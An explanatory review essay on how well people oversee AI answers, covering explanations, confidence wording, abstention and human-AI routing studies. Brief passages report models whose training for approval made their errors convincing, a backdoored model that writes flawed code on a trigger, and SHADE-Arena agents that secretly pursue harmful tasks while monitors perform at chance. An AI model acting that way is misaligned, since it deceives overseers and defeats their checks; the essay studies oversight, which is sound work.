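An explanation could help an overseer by giving her something to check, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. To measure which happens, Zhu and colleagues sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judges it correctly without an explanation. They then average the rater's accuracy with explanations across the groups, giving each equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, so she scores 50% even if the model is right 90% of the time.

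They also had nineteen undergraduates each judge eight answers to competition mathematics problems without an explanation and eight with one. The students' accuracy was 83.6% without explanations and 80.9% with them. This difference, about four verdicts out of 152, is too small to show that explanations do harm. The students had passed a placement test in mathematics and could evidently check many of the answers themselves, so the result is weak evidence about people who cannot.

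The AI raters judged many more answers. Explanations from more accurate models generally got lower scores, mainly because the raters caught fewer of those models' errors. Rewriting explanations in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably help, but adding information did. For mathematics, a method that compared the explanation with the model's other attempts at the problem and wrote any inconsistencies into the text raised scores by about 2 to 8 points. For factual questions, adding notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim raised scores by about 3 to 9 points.

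*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied which errors people notice in an explanation. Each of 800 participants saw one everyday scenario with a picture, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the chain of reasoning behind that verdict. The researchers left some chains intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar ones.

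| Reasoning chain | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were much worse at noticing missing steps than contradictions or invented details. If reports of an error in intact chains count as false alarms, d′ is about 0.75 for missing steps, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Readers can find a contradiction in the text, but they have to work out that a step is missing. Similarly, consultants in the debate experiments misled judges mostly by leaving evidence out. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six AI models produced without any tampering, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of their chains.

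Some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, which isn't really an oversight failure. The study also asked everyone directly whether there was an error. People who read an explanation without being asked this may notice fewer errors.

Participants who missed an error in a flawed chain gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as people who had read an intact chain. Those who noticed the error gave 3.30 and 1.99. The researchers didn't assign people to notice or miss errors, so sceptical people looking harder may explain part of this gap. But the pattern is what we would expect if an error lowers trust only when people notice it.

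The researchers also varied the tone. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of chains with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, but their average trust ratings hardly differed. These percentages appear to include the intact chains, because the average for flawed chains alone is about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less inclined to report an error in any chain, as well as worse at noticing real ones.

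### What readers infer about a model's confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these can indicate how likely an answer is to be right, but readers usually see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the models' probabilities with readers' estimates. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o gave to academic and trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

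People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers had spread the questions across levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so part of the overestimate may come from people expecting an easier mix of questions.

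In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report that well-calibrated numerical confidence scores also helped, improving the accuracy of decisions by about 20% among 184 people solving logic puzzles with AI advice.

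Zhu and colleagues had less success with wording. They rewrote the explanations in which a model had the least confidence so that they sounded uncertain, but AI raters became hardly any better at judging the answers. Making every explanation sound uncertain worked about as well. This needn't conflict with the result from Steyvers and colleagues, because most of their participants lacked expertise in the subjects and had few clues besides the wording. Raters who can follow the mathematics have less use for it. Both approaches also depend on the model's confidence being informative, and Zhu and colleagues found that it often wasn't enough to identify the answers that needed a warning.

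A model's confident wording is not a reliable sign that its answer is right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to express their level of confidence in each answer to an academic question. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and about 15% in French, German and Japanese. With such wording, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German. It got only 23% of all the four-option questions right in German, about what guessing would achieve, yet it still used confident wording.

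The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of the three other languages and showed them hard geography questions with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or abstain by looking up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

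Multiplying these rates by the error rates gives the chance that someone relies on a strongly worded answer and is misled. For GPT-4o, this is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7.5%, in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers with the same wording. That had to be true in the experiment, because nobody saw the answers, but a reader who sees the whole reply may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calculation also uses error rates from a different set of questions.

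Hedging protects speakers of some languages better than others. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but participants also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese. An employer who tested a cautious phrase only on English speakers could overestimate how many Japanese speakers would check an answer because of it.

People may also credit an AI system with confidence that its words don't express. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which participants watched people and AI systems make choices and rated how confident each seemed. Participants rated the AI systems as more confident even when they behaved identically to the people. The difference appeared in visual tasks and general-knowledge questions and was smaller when the task was to recognize emotions. According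 to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants also thought an agent was more confident when it answered quickly.

A further manipulation showed that the difference came from what participants already believed about the agents' abilities. It may be reasonable to expect an AI system to be more confident than a person if it really is more accurate. Someone can also think an agent is confident without believing its answer. The risk is that an overseer will read an AI system's plain statements as confident even on subjects where the system is much less reliable.

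### When people reject a confident machine

Confident AI answers don't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether personal accounts, such as descriptions of a car accident, were true or lies. Next to each account, participants saw a verdict from a fictitious AI system on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (true), and they answered on an identical slider. The researchers made the verdicts right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

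Participants resisted accusations far more than they resisted verdicts of "true". Their own answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the accusations they saw, but only 5 points closer to "a lie" than the verdicts of "true". Accusations averaged about −25, and people's answers to them averaged about −5, close to undecided. The more confident the accusation, the further people moved away from it.

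The scale explains part of that last pattern. A person who ignored the AI system would give the same answer whether its verdict was −5 or −45, and that answer would be much further from −45. But people's deviations grew with the AI system's confidence only when it accused someone of lying, so the scale can't be the whole explanation. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar. People who thought they were better than the AI system at spotting lies also deviated more.

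This reluctance hurt people's judgments when the AI system was accurate. Its ratings separated true accounts from lies with an AUROC of 0.90, while the ratings of the people it advised reached only 0.76. With the inaccurate system, the system's AUROC was 0.54 and the people's was 0.57, which isn't a clear difference. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one. People therefore did no worse for distrusting the system's confidence, but they were wrong to distrust its accusations when it was accurate.

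Whether a confident claim persuades people thus depends partly on what they would have to do if they believed it. Accepting an accusation is harder than accepting a trivia answer because it means condemning someone. An overseer might similarly dismiss an AI system's warning that a colleague's work contains an error, though she may not be as protective of another AI system's work.

### Errors that abstention misses

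An overseer who follows Chow's rule can't observe her chance of being right, so she uses how sure she feels instead. A convincing wrong answer makes her feel sure, so she follows the rule and gives a verdict.

Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, so every false acceptance in their experiment came from someone who had stated at least 75% confidence. Allowing people to decline whenever they answered "unsure" would have removed none of these errors. Some evaluators might have answered "unsure" more often under a payment scheme that didn't punish doubt, but that wouldn't have prevented the errors about which they felt no doubt.

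The imaginary overseer Dana shows how much damage this can do without changing her overall accuracy. Of her 100 cases, 60 seemed clear and 40 unclear, and she would have misjudged 16 of the unclear ones. Suppose training makes 10 of those 16 answers look clear to her, and she still misjudges them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases judged correctly | 54 of 60 | 54 of 70 |
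| Unclear cases judged correctly | 24 of 40 | 24 of 30 |
| Accuracy if she judges everything | 78% | 78% |
| Coverage if she declines unclear cases | 60% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 77% |
| Score with a 3-point penalty for errors | 36 | 6 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Dana is now slightly more accurate on the cases that seem unclear (80%) than on those that seem clear (77%). She scores 6 points by declining the unclear cases, but would score 12 by judging every case. A stricter cutoff can't fix this, because how certain she feels no longer indicates which verdicts are right. Her employer might welcome the change, since her coverage has risen and her accuracy on a full set of cases looks the same.

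A cutoff based on the old model's answers would still look sensible, so the employer has to test her again with answers from the newly trained model.

A second source of doubt could help if it doesn't depend on how convincing Dana finds the answer. The model's internal confidence is an obvious candidate, but it separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for one method across 30 combinations of model and task. It also gives an example in which a model with well-calibrated confidence has to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

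Detectors that read a model's internal activity can fail in this situation too. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and one detector reached an AUROC of 99.3% on it. Wen and colleagues adapted that detector, but it was little better than guessing on the models trained for approval, whose errors ordinary training had made convincing.

Random rechecking is a more direct option when someone can establish the right answer. If experts recheck a random 20 of Dana's 70 confident verdicts, they can expect to find four or five errors, compared with two in 20 before the training. Organizations often save their experts for the cases that ordinary reviewers decline. Here, those experts would see the 30 cases Dana declined but none of the 10 errors that had moved into her confident verdicts.

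## Experiments in which people may say "I don't know"

Under Chow's threshold rule, an overseer should decline to answer when her chance of being right is too low given the penalty for a wrong answer. Psychologists studied whether people behave this way long before people began checking AI answers. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) distinguish monitoring, which is judging how likely one's best answer is to be right, from control, which is deciding how likely it has to be before one gives it.

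Someone who says "I don't know" too rarely may have set her confidence threshold for answering too low, or she may feel sure of wrong answers. A bigger penalty for mistakes might lead her to raise the threshold, but even a sensible threshold won't stop her from giving wrong answers she feels sure of.

### Forced and free answers to the same questions

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first Roman emperor. Some students had to recall the answer, and others picked it from five options. All the students first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and stated how likely each answer was to be right. They then took the test again and could skip questions. Some earned one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while others earned one and lost ten.

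| | Had to answer | Could skip, error costs 1 | Could skip, error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: accuracy on answers given | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Recall: right answers out of all questions | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Five options: accuracy on answers given | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Five options: right answers out of all questions | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

With the one-shekel penalty, students who had to recall answers gave about half of their answers and withheld the rest. They were right on 76% of the answers they gave, and the published figures imply that only about one in six of the withheld answers was right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, they scored about 26 points per 100 questions, compared with about -7 if they had answered everything.

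The researchers estimated each student's threshold by finding the confidence level that best separated given answers from withheld ones. These thresholds matched 92% of the decisions. The average threshold was 61% with the one-shekel penalty and 84% with the ten-shekel penalty, while the best thresholds under Chow's rule are 50% and 91%. The students responded to the penalty, though less than they should have. The experimenters had promised that nobody would pay a net loss, which may have made the larger penalty less frightening. Under that penalty, the students' accuracy was close to the 91% at which losses cancel gains, so they would have done about as well by skipping every question.

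Caution also led them to give fewer right answers. The table shows only part of this drop, because the students with the ten-shekel penalty had done better from the start. After adjusting for that, Koriat and Goldsmith estimate that the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and reduced right answers from 45% to 39% of all questions.

A given increase in the threshold loses more right answers when the threshold is already high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in one of the paper's simulations. With a threshold of t, her accuracy on the questions she answers is (1 + t)/2, and she answers (1 − t²)/2 of all questions correctly. Raising the threshold from 0 to 50% increases her accuracy from 50% to 75% but loses a quarter of her right answers. Raising it from 50% to 90% adds another 20 points of accuracy but loses more than half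 of the right answers she gave at a threshold of 0.

### Questions that feel easier than they are

The students could choose well which questions to skip because they tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The researchers measured this with gamma, a statistic that, like the AUROC, compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gamma ignores ties and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformative confidence. It averaged 0.87 when students recalled answers, so the right answer had the higher confidence in about 94% of pairs without ties.

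In a second experiment, 30 students answered questions that included 30 ordinary and 30 deceptive ones. A deceptive question readily brings a wrong answer to mind. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, many people confidently name Sydney.

The students' average confidence was about the same on the ordinary questions (31%) as on the deceptive ones (32%), but they got 28% of the ordinary questions right and only 12% of the deceptive ones. Gamma fell from 0.90 to 0.26, so on the deceptive questions a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only about 63% of pairs.

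Yet the students relied on their confidence almost as much for deceptive questions as for ordinary ones. The gamma correlation between their confidence and their decision to answer was 0.88 for deceptive questions and 0.95 for ordinary ones. Their average confidence in the answers they chose to give to deceptive questions was 67%. Persuasive wrong answers from an AI system can mislead overseers in the same way.

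### Film questions that the AI got wrong

An AI system can also supply an answer when a person has none in mind. In a July 2026 preprint, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested how this affects whether people decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants tried to answer six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline any question.

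The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got many of them right. The experiments therefore measure what people do with bad advice when they are free to say "I don't know", not how accurate AI advice usually is.

In the first experiment, 314 people answered either alone or with the option of asking the AI system. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those with AI. The system had failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and used recorded replies instead. In the repeat, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with AI declined 3%.

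The other three experiments added financial stakes for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The experiments also differed in other details, so the table lists them separately. Experiment 2, with 812 people, asked participants how confident they were after every question. Experiment 3, with 843, dropped the confidence question and reminded people of the stakes each time. Experiment 4, with 853, displayed the AI's reply automatically.

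| Experiment | Declined, without AI → with AI | Right out of all questions | Right out of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no stakes | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 33% → 10% |
| 2, stakes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 42% → 18% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 41% → 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 45% → 17% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 41% → 7% |
| 4, stakes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 45% → 15% |

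The last column is the share of right answers divided by the share of questions answered. This assumes that the published accuracy covers all six questions, including those a person declined. It almost certainly does, because otherwise anyone who declined all six would have no accuracy score and would have to be left out, and the analyses of experiments 3 and 4 leave out only one person in total.

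People with AI answered nearly every question, and their answers were right far less often than those of people without AI. Under the payment rule, people without AI lost an average of 3 to 7 cents over the six questions, and people with AI lost 36 to 39 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

Most people with AI seem to have copied its answers. Of the 18 recorded replies, a green turtle was acceptable by the researchers' answer key, and a white uniform with blue trim arguably was too, so someone who copied every reply would have got 6% to 11% right on average. People with AI got 7% to 11% right when there were no stakes.

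The answer key makes the damage look somewhat worse than it was. It accepts "a car" as the vehicle that one character drives, but evidently counts the AI's "Fiat 500" as wrong. A person who would have written "a car" on her own may have lost the point by copying the AI's more specific answer. People can also avoid a mistake by answering vaguely instead of declining, an option that Koriat and Goldsmith mention but leave out of their experiments.

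### What stakes and unrequested advice changed

Stakes made people without AI decline to answer more often, by 4 to 9 percentage points, though the increase was statistically clear only in experiment 3. Among people with AI, the rate of declining rose by less than 1 point in experiment 2 and by about 6 points in experiments 3 and 4. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes, but they found no sign of this in percentage points. The relative increase was much larger with AI. In experiment 3, the rate rose from 1.7% to 7.8% with AI and from 31.7% to 40.7% without it.

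Stakes also made people rely on the AI less. In experiment 3, they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. In experiment 4, they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, but their share of right answers still rose from 7% to 14%, so they must have rejected it more often.

Advice made people say "I don't know" less often, and the drop was about the same whether the advice appeared automatically or only on request. This is unsurprising, since people who could request advice did so on most questions. Making advice optional therefore does little to prevent the drop.

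In experiment 2, people without AI declined only 17% of the questions when there were no stakes, about half the rate in experiments 3 and 4. The researchers suggest that asking for confidence may have encouraged guessing. That seems plausible, because a person can express doubt without declining if she can answer "green" and then report 10% confidence. The experiments recruited separate groups of people, so the comparison isn't conclusive. If the explanation is right, an employer who asks overseers for a probability should expect them to abstain less, and should use the probabilities to decide which verdicts to set aside.

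### A lower bar or a stronger feeling of knowing?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, though they leave other explanations open. Their confidence data favour one of these, that people with AI decline to answer less often because they feel more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence without stakes was 30 on a 100-point scale for people without AI and 76 for people with it. An increase that large could eliminate most "I don't know" responses even if everyone's threshold stayed the same.

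The threshold also had little room to fall. People without AI answered 83% of the questions despite their low confidence. Even if they reported zero confidence whenever they declined, their confidence on the questions they answered averaged only about 36, so many of them were evidently willing to answer while expecting to be wrong.

The modest effect of stakes fits this explanation too. A penalty gives people a reason to raise their threshold for answering, but someone who feels 76% sure has no reason to decline when a mistake costs only as much as a right answer earns. A stake larger than 10 cents might have had more effect.

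These data can't rule out a lower threshold. People reported their confidence after answering, and having just typed an answer may have made them feel surer of it. Koriat and Goldsmith's two-stage method would help. Participants, with or without AI, would first have to answer every question and state their confidence. They would then learn that they could withdraw answers. If people with AI kept answers at confidence levels where people without it withdrew them, their threshold would be lower.

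The researchers argue that relying on this AI can't count as sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way to know that. The paper describes no warning about the AI's accuracy, and participants didn't learn which answers were right during the experiment. Someone who never noticed the uniform in a film and believes that chatbots get such questions right three times in four is overestimating this AI, but given that belief, it is reasonable for her to answer rather than say "I don't know".

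That defence is weaker for people who would have known the answer. People with AI answered more questions but gave fewer right answers in total, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. Some of them must have abandoned a right answer or never tried to think of one.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an assistant whose advice was right about half the time. Participants solved seven reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

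Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. The researchers chose which answer at random for each puzzle. Participants couldn't decline to answer, so the experiments show how people treat bad advice but not whether they would rather have abstained.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI got 46% of the puzzles right, while those with access to it got 71% right when its advice was right and 32% when it was wrong. People with access consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its advice was wrong, they followed the advice 80% of the time.

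That last figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure. If the AI affected only people who consulted it, consulting it when it was wrong lowered their chance of answering correctly by about 27 percentage points.

People with AI advice answered correctly about 51% of the time, averaged over right and wrong advice, which was five points more than people without it. Their confidence was 12 points higher, at 77% compared with 65%, and it didn't clearly fall when a person happened to receive more wrong advice.

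The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, accuracy was 33% with the time limit and 47% without the limit. The limit didn't make people consult the AI more often or follow wrong advice more readily. Among people who consulted the AI at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where the AI was wrong was 12% with the limit and 20% without. Some of that difference may come from people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

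In the third experiment, half or slightly more of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed correct advice a little more often, so they had become more selective instead of simply distrusting the AI.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
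|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 42% | 64% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 69% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 31% | 46% |

Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general but didn't reduce the harm from wrong advice. That harm was about 12 points without them and 19 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the researchers always combined pay with feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

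Participants were about equally confident whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, although their accuracy differed by 37 points. In either case, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being right. At that rate, going from 60% to 90% confidence would multiply the odds by about 1.8, compared with six for a perfectly calibrated person. If participants had been able to decline whenever they felt unsure, they would have avoided some mistakes, but few of those that came from the AI.

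### From using an answer to judging one

Marcoccia and colleagues note that their result is untested for AI systems that are usually right. Such a system might reduce how often people decline to answer by just as much, but declining less often would be good policy for people who can't check its answers, as long as mistakes have minor consequences. A low overall rate of declining therefore wouldn't show whether people were being careless. An experiment would have to vary the consequences of mistakes and compare how often people decline when the AI is right with how often they decline when it is wrong.

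Telling participants the AI's error rate would help distinguish a lower threshold for answering from misplaced trust. If they learn that the AI gets nine in ten questions of this kind wrong, those who believe this and have no answer of their own should say "I don't know". If they copy the AI anyway and report low confidence, a low threshold would explain it. The feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment came close to revealing the error rate, and people still followed 58% of the wrong advice they had asked for. However, they had at most seven puzzles to learn from, and about half of the advice was right.

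Overseeing an AI also differs from answering film questions because an overseer has to judge whether the AI's answer is right, while the film participants had to produce an answer and could borrow the AI's. An overseer may find it easier to say "I can't tell" because her job is to find mistakes. But she always has an answer in front of her, as participants did in the fourth film experiment, so she never faces a question with no answer in mind, when "I don't know" is the obvious reply. Researchers could test this with the same film questions by asking participants to mark a mixture of right and wrong AI answers as "right", "wrong" or "can't tell".

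### Recognising questions that have no answer

People can notice when a question cannot be answered as posed. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, asked people to sort questions into "answerable" and "not definitively answerable". Some were school mathematics problems missing a necessary number, and others were common-sense questions. Each person judged three questions of each kind and then wrote either the answer or what information was missing.

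The researchers' statistical model put the probability that the 83 people in the analysis recognised unanswerable questions better than chance at 96%. They were more accurate on answerable questions, mainly because of the mathematics problems. They took about as long to reject a question as to answer one. Offering more points for a question made them slower and their written responses somewhat more accurate, but the gain in accuracy seems to have come mostly from the answerable questions.

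The conditions favoured declining to answer. Participants saw examples of unanswerable questions beforehand, so they knew to look for gaps, and they were not shown an AI answer. The researchers excluded 43 of the 126 people they recruited for failing an attention check, which probably removed many careless readers. Readers can also spot a missing number from the question itself, whereas an overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge a proof may not notice that anything is missing.

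The materials would suit a test closer to oversight. Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave such questions to AI reasoning models, which abstained less reliably than people and often answered anyway. Researchers could show people those answers, without warning them that some questions lack a solution, and measure how many still notice that a number is missing when the model has confidently filled it in.

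## Trials that divide the judging between people and machines by confidence

When an overseer declines to judge a case, another judge can take it. Several research teams have used this idea to divide judging between people and AI systems. One judge, usually an AI system, rates every answer and states its confidence in each verdict. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stand, and the remaining answers go to another judge, whose verdicts replace the first ones. Researchers call this routing, deferral or hybridization.

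Compared with using the first judge alone, routing changes overall accuracy by

share of cases passed on × (second judge's accuracy on them − first judge's accuracy on them).

Suppose an AI judge is right 90% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on the tenth of answers it is least sure about. Having a person judge that tenth instead adds 1.5 correct verdicts per 100 answers if she gets 70% of them right, even if she is right only 75% of the time overall. If she gets 50% of them right, it loses half a correct verdict per 100. When every case must get a verdict and all mistakes are equally bad, the AI should pass a case to the person whenever she is more likely to get it right. The threshold then depends on how accurate each judge is on that case, rather than on payoffs as in Chow's rule.

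A system can use either the machine's confidence or the person's to decide who judges each case. Using the machine's confidence saves labour, because people see only the cases the machine is unsure about. Using the person's confidence requires a person to judge every case first, and the machine then takes over the ones the person doubts. All the studies below use the machine's confidence, and one also tried rules that take the person's confidence into account.

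### Giving people the machine's doubtful verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's chat model. Judges decided whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the researchers scored their answers against labels from high-quality human raters. An AI system searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was its most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating. In the first round, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without the system's help.

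The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. Using the most common rating from several people raised human accuracy to 80.6%. The researchers kept the AI system's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority verdict for the other 280 sentences, which gave a combined accuracy of 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the people were more accurate than the AI system (71.3% compared with 60.5%), so using their verdicts added about 30 correct answers.

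The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the combination's measured performance. The combination also beat the AI system alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

A larger limitation is that people never saw the errors the AI system was confident about. Going by the published figures, it made about 236 errors, of which 111 were among the 280 sentences it passed to people. The other 125 went unchecked, so combined accuracy would have been only 93.5% even if people had correctly judged every sentence they received.

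People could also answer "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked them to avoid this and the researchers scored it as wrong. This effectively kept people from abstaining, although the machine could pass on cases where its confidence was low.

### What to show the people who take over

In a second round, Jain and colleagues focused on sentences the AI system was unsure about. They divided people into ten groups of about 72, gave one group no help, and showed the others different parts of the AI system's work. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences.

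| What people saw | When the AI system was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and ratings | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, ratings and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw the AI system's reasoning and ratings followed them too readily, whether or not they also saw its confidence. The accuracy they lost when the system was wrong mostly offset what they gained when it was right, and their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. An overall rating with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled people, while an overall rating alone did no clear harm.

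Search results and evidence were the only display that helped people when the AI system was right without hurting them when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a good quotation is still useful even if the AI system drew the wrong conclusion from it. People also had no rating to copy, so they had to draw a conclusion themselves.

One group saw two sets of evidence and reasoning for opposite ratings, much like a one-round debate. This didn't mislead people, but it didn't help them. It was a weak test of debate because the researchers hadn't trained the AI system to argue both sides, and the display was twice as long as any other, so people may have ignored it.

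The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, to take majority verdicts. These were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences and raised combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice probably explains part of the increase, because people from the earlier rounds could take part in this one, while the 89.3% came from the first round.

A later round supports that suspicion. On the full set, individuals working without help were now 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%, and routing to unassisted people gave 90.3%. The evidence display no longer made a clear difference, and showing ratings and confidence along with the rest of the AI system's work now lowered accuracy. An organization that chose its display by testing beginners could therefore hinder the same people a few months later.

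### Routing across more varied tasks

Fact-checking single sentences may suit routing unusually well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried a wider range of questions in a 2026 follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, led by Rishub Jain, one of the DeepMind study's two first authors. They used graduate-level science questions, long stories, web-search questions, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI judge, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. The 420 people in the main part of the study weren't experts, and at least three of them answered each question.

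The researchers used 40% of the questions to recalibrate the confidence ratings and set the thresholds, then measured accuracy on the rest. This avoids the DeepMind study's problem of choosing a threshold on the test questions.

| | All 952 test questions | The 122 on which the AI was least sure |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| Majority of three people | 49.9% | 35.2% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% | 41.8% |
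| Perfect routing | about 78% | 53.3% |

Perfect routing means choosing the right answer whenever either the AI or the people had it. The simplest practical rule used only the AI's confidence. A second rule chose the people's answer only when the AI was unsure and the people were sure. A third did so only when the AI was unsure and less confident than the people. On the full set, these rules scored between 69.2% and 69.3%, so adding the people's confidence made almost no difference.

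The best rules got about four more questions right out of 952 than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the true gain could easily be zero.

They see routing as the bottleneck because people could have corrected some of the AI's errors. On 19 of the 122 questions that were hardest for the AI, the people's majority answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The best routing rule gained only five correct answers, and even that figure is biased upward because it comes from picking the best of several rules after seeing the results.

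One problem is that an AI's low confidence shows that a question is hard, but not whether people would find it easier. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AI got 19.3% right and the people 12.5%, so people there would judge the AI's doubtful answers no better than the AI does. A good router has to predict which judge is more likely to be right on a given question, and the AI's confidence at best predicts its own accuracy.

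On the deception transcripts, every measure of AI confidence that the researchers tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance, and recalibration can't fix that. The worst results came from SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent may secretly pursue a harmful task alongside its assigned one. The AI judge was right 57.8% of the time and the people 42.2%. About two-thirds of the SHADE-Arena transcripts in the study were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would probably have beaten both.

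People's confidence carried only a little information. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.253, about the same as answering "50%" to everything. Recalibration improved the score to 0.222.

The kind of question might be a better guide than confidence for deciding whether a person or the AI should judge. Among the web-search questions, the 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong all asked for a single fact that a direct search could find. The AI did better on questions that required a chain of facts. A system could send simple lookups to people and multi-step questions to the AI, but the researchers found this pattern after the fact and would have to confirm it on new questions.

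### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least sure about. A separate group of 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individually, they were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without this help and 37.7% for the AI alone.

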